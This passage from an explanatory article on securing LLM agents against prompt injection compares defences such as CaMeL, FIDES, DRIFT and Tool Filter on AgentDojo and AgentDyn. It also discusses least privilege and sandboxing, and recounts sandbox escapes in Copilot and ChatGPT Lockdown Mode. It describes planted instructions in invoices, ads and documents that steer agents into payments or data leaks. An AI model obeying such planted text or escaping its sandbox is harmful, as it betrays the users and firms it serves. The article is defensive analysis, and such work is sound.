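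Someone also has to write the rules and assign the labels. An email program can use a message's sender and recipients to work out who may read it, although those people may since have shared it more widely. A firm could mark a document as trusted after a classifier has passed it, but the guarantee would be only as good as the classifier. Rules about single calls can miss problems that develop over a run. According to *CaMeLoT*, CaMeL has no general language for rules about complete runs, so it has no natural way to require, for example, that every payment eventually gets a receipt.

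### When the instructions are in the document

Many banking tasks that FIDES failed required the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. FIDES blocked them by design, since its rules can't distinguish a helpful instruction in a file from a planted one. AgentDojo contains few tasks of this kind, so a defence can score well on it by making the agent stick to its first plan and ignore every instruction it reads. In *AgentDyn*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) count only six of AgentDojo's 97 tasks that require the agent to change its plan as it works, though Costa and colleagues use a wider definition that covers over 40 percent of the banking and Slack tasks.

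AgentDyn, which shares several researchers with AgentSys, removes this shortcut. Its 60 tasks involve shopping, managing code on GitHub and everyday errands, and take about seven steps on average, twice as many as in AgentDojo. In each task, the agent has to follow at least one helpful instruction that it finds along the way. For example, it may be told to enter a one-time code that an online shop has just emailed, or to download the latest changes from GitHub before uploading its own. In one case, the user asks the agent to follow the instructions in a colleague's email. The attacks appear in places an outsider could plausibly write to, such as an advertisement on a web page rather than the page's main text.

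These are the results with GPT-4o:

| Design | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 55.5% | 37.8% |
| Tool Filter | 8.3% | 4.9% | 4.2% |
| Progent | 6.7% | 5.8% | 1.7% |
| DRIFT | 30.0% | 27.1% | 0.8% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 0% | 0% |

CaMeL's perfect security score means little here, because an agent that did nothing would get the same score. Li and colleagues explain that CaMeL fixes its program before the shop asks for the code, so the program has no step for finding it. Tool Filter has a model choose the necessary tools at the start, and it usually removes tools that the agent needs later.

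The test is harsher than normal use in two ways. Every task requires a change of plan, whereas many requests to a real assistant don't. Li and colleagues also told the agents to finish without asking the user for confirmation, because many had stopped to ask. In normal use, a bookkeeper could approve the extra step. The result for CaMeL may also depend on the rules someone writes for it. *AutoDojo* (2026) left CaMeL out of its tests on these tasks because CaMeL needs extensive rules for each set of tasks.

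Li and colleagues suggest that training the model may be the more practical defence. Meta SecAlign, the specially trained Llama model, completed 55 percent of the tasks, and 9 percent of attacks on it succeeded. But those attacks were fixed, and Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attack had succeeded against the same model almost every time. Newer models did better without any added defensive design. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 68 percent of tasks under attacks written for these scenarios, and 3 percent of those attacks succeeded. Li and colleagues regard their attacks as weak against such models, so a determined attacker would probably succeed more often.

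There may be no general rule for when an agent should follow instructions in a document. Using a code from a shop's official address is fine if the user is shopping there, but following an order from the same address to change her password may not be. A firm can approve certain instructions from certain sources in advance, or ask the user each time. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, discusses a paper whose designs make an explicit tradeoff, preventing agents "from solving arbitrary tasks" so that they can do a smaller range of tasks more safely.

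### Containment

Containment limits the damage from an injection without examining what the agent has read. Its oldest principle is least privilege, which means giving a program only the rights its task needs. An assistant that summarises one invoice needs access to that file, not the whole mailbox. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) makes the related point that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without determining which actions it is authorised to take there.

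Least privilege works best when the attacker's goal requires access that the user's task doesn't. In Costa and colleagues' tests, Tool Filter cut successful attacks from 152 to 20 by removing unnecessary tools. It can't help when the task and the attack need the same tool, since an agent that can pay the user's bill can also pay the attacker. Tool Filter's failure on AgentDyn also shows that it isn't always possible to predict which rights a task will need.

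Meta suggests running a research agent's browser in a sandbox with no saved logins, so a misled agent can visit the user's bank but can't get into her account. To keep the agent from leaking data, a developer can limit whom it can send data to, stop its answers from loading outside images, and let it open only web addresses supplied by a trusted source. The developer also has to account for services that fetch pages on the agent's behalf, as Teams and Bing did in the attacks on Copilot.

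All these barriers are software, so they can have ordinary bugs. Rubrik Zero Labs' *Breaking the M365 Copilot Sandbox with ChatMate* (2026) describes how a malicious document could make Copilot run code, escape its sandbox and give an attacker a two-way connection to the user's chat. An attacker who can read the replies can adapt the next instruction to them, which someone who only hides instructions in an invoice normally can't do.

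ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode, an optional setting for people who handle very sensitive information, restricts connections to outside services and limits or disables features such as live browsing, agent mode and file downloads. TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment* reports that the security company Check Point found a way around it through ChatGPT's previews of web pages. The previews ran in a sandbox, but windows opened from them were not subject to its restrictions. An attacker could have used this to steal data or show the user a convincing fake page. OpenAI fixed the flaw on its own servers.

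Developers can fully fix faults like these, unlike prompt injection itself, because they can specify exactly what the barrier should do and test whether it does. But each new feature, such as a page preview, needs its own check. A second barrier also helps. If the sandbox fails but the agent's credential covers only one file, the attacker can access only that file.

### More inputs, more writers and more agents

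A correct rule in CaMeL or FIDES works as well for the ten-thousandth document as for the first. If the interpreter never sends mail to an address from an outside file, the probability of that action is zero for each document and remains zero for any number of them. This isn't so for designs that only make success unlikely. At AgentSys's rate of 0.78 percent per attack, 100 independent attacks would have a

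1 − (1 − 0.0078)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 54%

chance of at least one success, or less if the attacks resemble each other. False content is a problem for all of these designs, because each further document is another chance for a wrong number to get into a summary. The approvals in the Rule of Two grow as well. If the assistant drafts ten times as many emails to strangers, the bookkeeper has ten times as many to check.

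A design copes better with more writers if its rules refer to roles instead of named people. The rule "only employees may influence a payment" doesn't need to change when a firm grows from 20 people to 200, provided that the software knows who is an employee, whereas a list of names must be updated whenever someone joins or leaves. The labels that record who could have written the data and who may read it also become more restrictive as the agent combines documents. Each document can add possible writers and remove permitted readers, but never the reverse, so an assistant that combines many shared files may produce a report that it isn't allowed to send to anyone.

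A firm with several agents can satisfy the Rule of Two for each one and still break it overall. For example, one agent might read invoices and have no other access, while another can search the accounts and make payments but reads only messages from colleagues' agents. Neither has all three properties, but if the first agent writes to the second, text from a supplier's invoice can reach the agent that makes payments. The firm has to treat such messages as untrustworthy input, or restrict them to fixed choices and numbers with a record of their source. FIDES's labels would work across agents only if every agent passed them on and none could change them.

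The number of rules grows fastest when a firm adds tools and kinds of source together, because it may have to decide separately about each combination. An average AgentDojo task has about 20 tools, which make 100 combinations with five kinds of source. The 33 tools in AgentDyn make 330 with ten kinds. Li and colleagues found that at this scale, Progent's mistakes in assigning permissions accumulated during long tasks until it had blocked almost every useful tool. A firm can refuse every combination that nobody has decided on yet, which keeps the agent safe while the list is incomplete, but each missing entry may then stop it from finishing a task.
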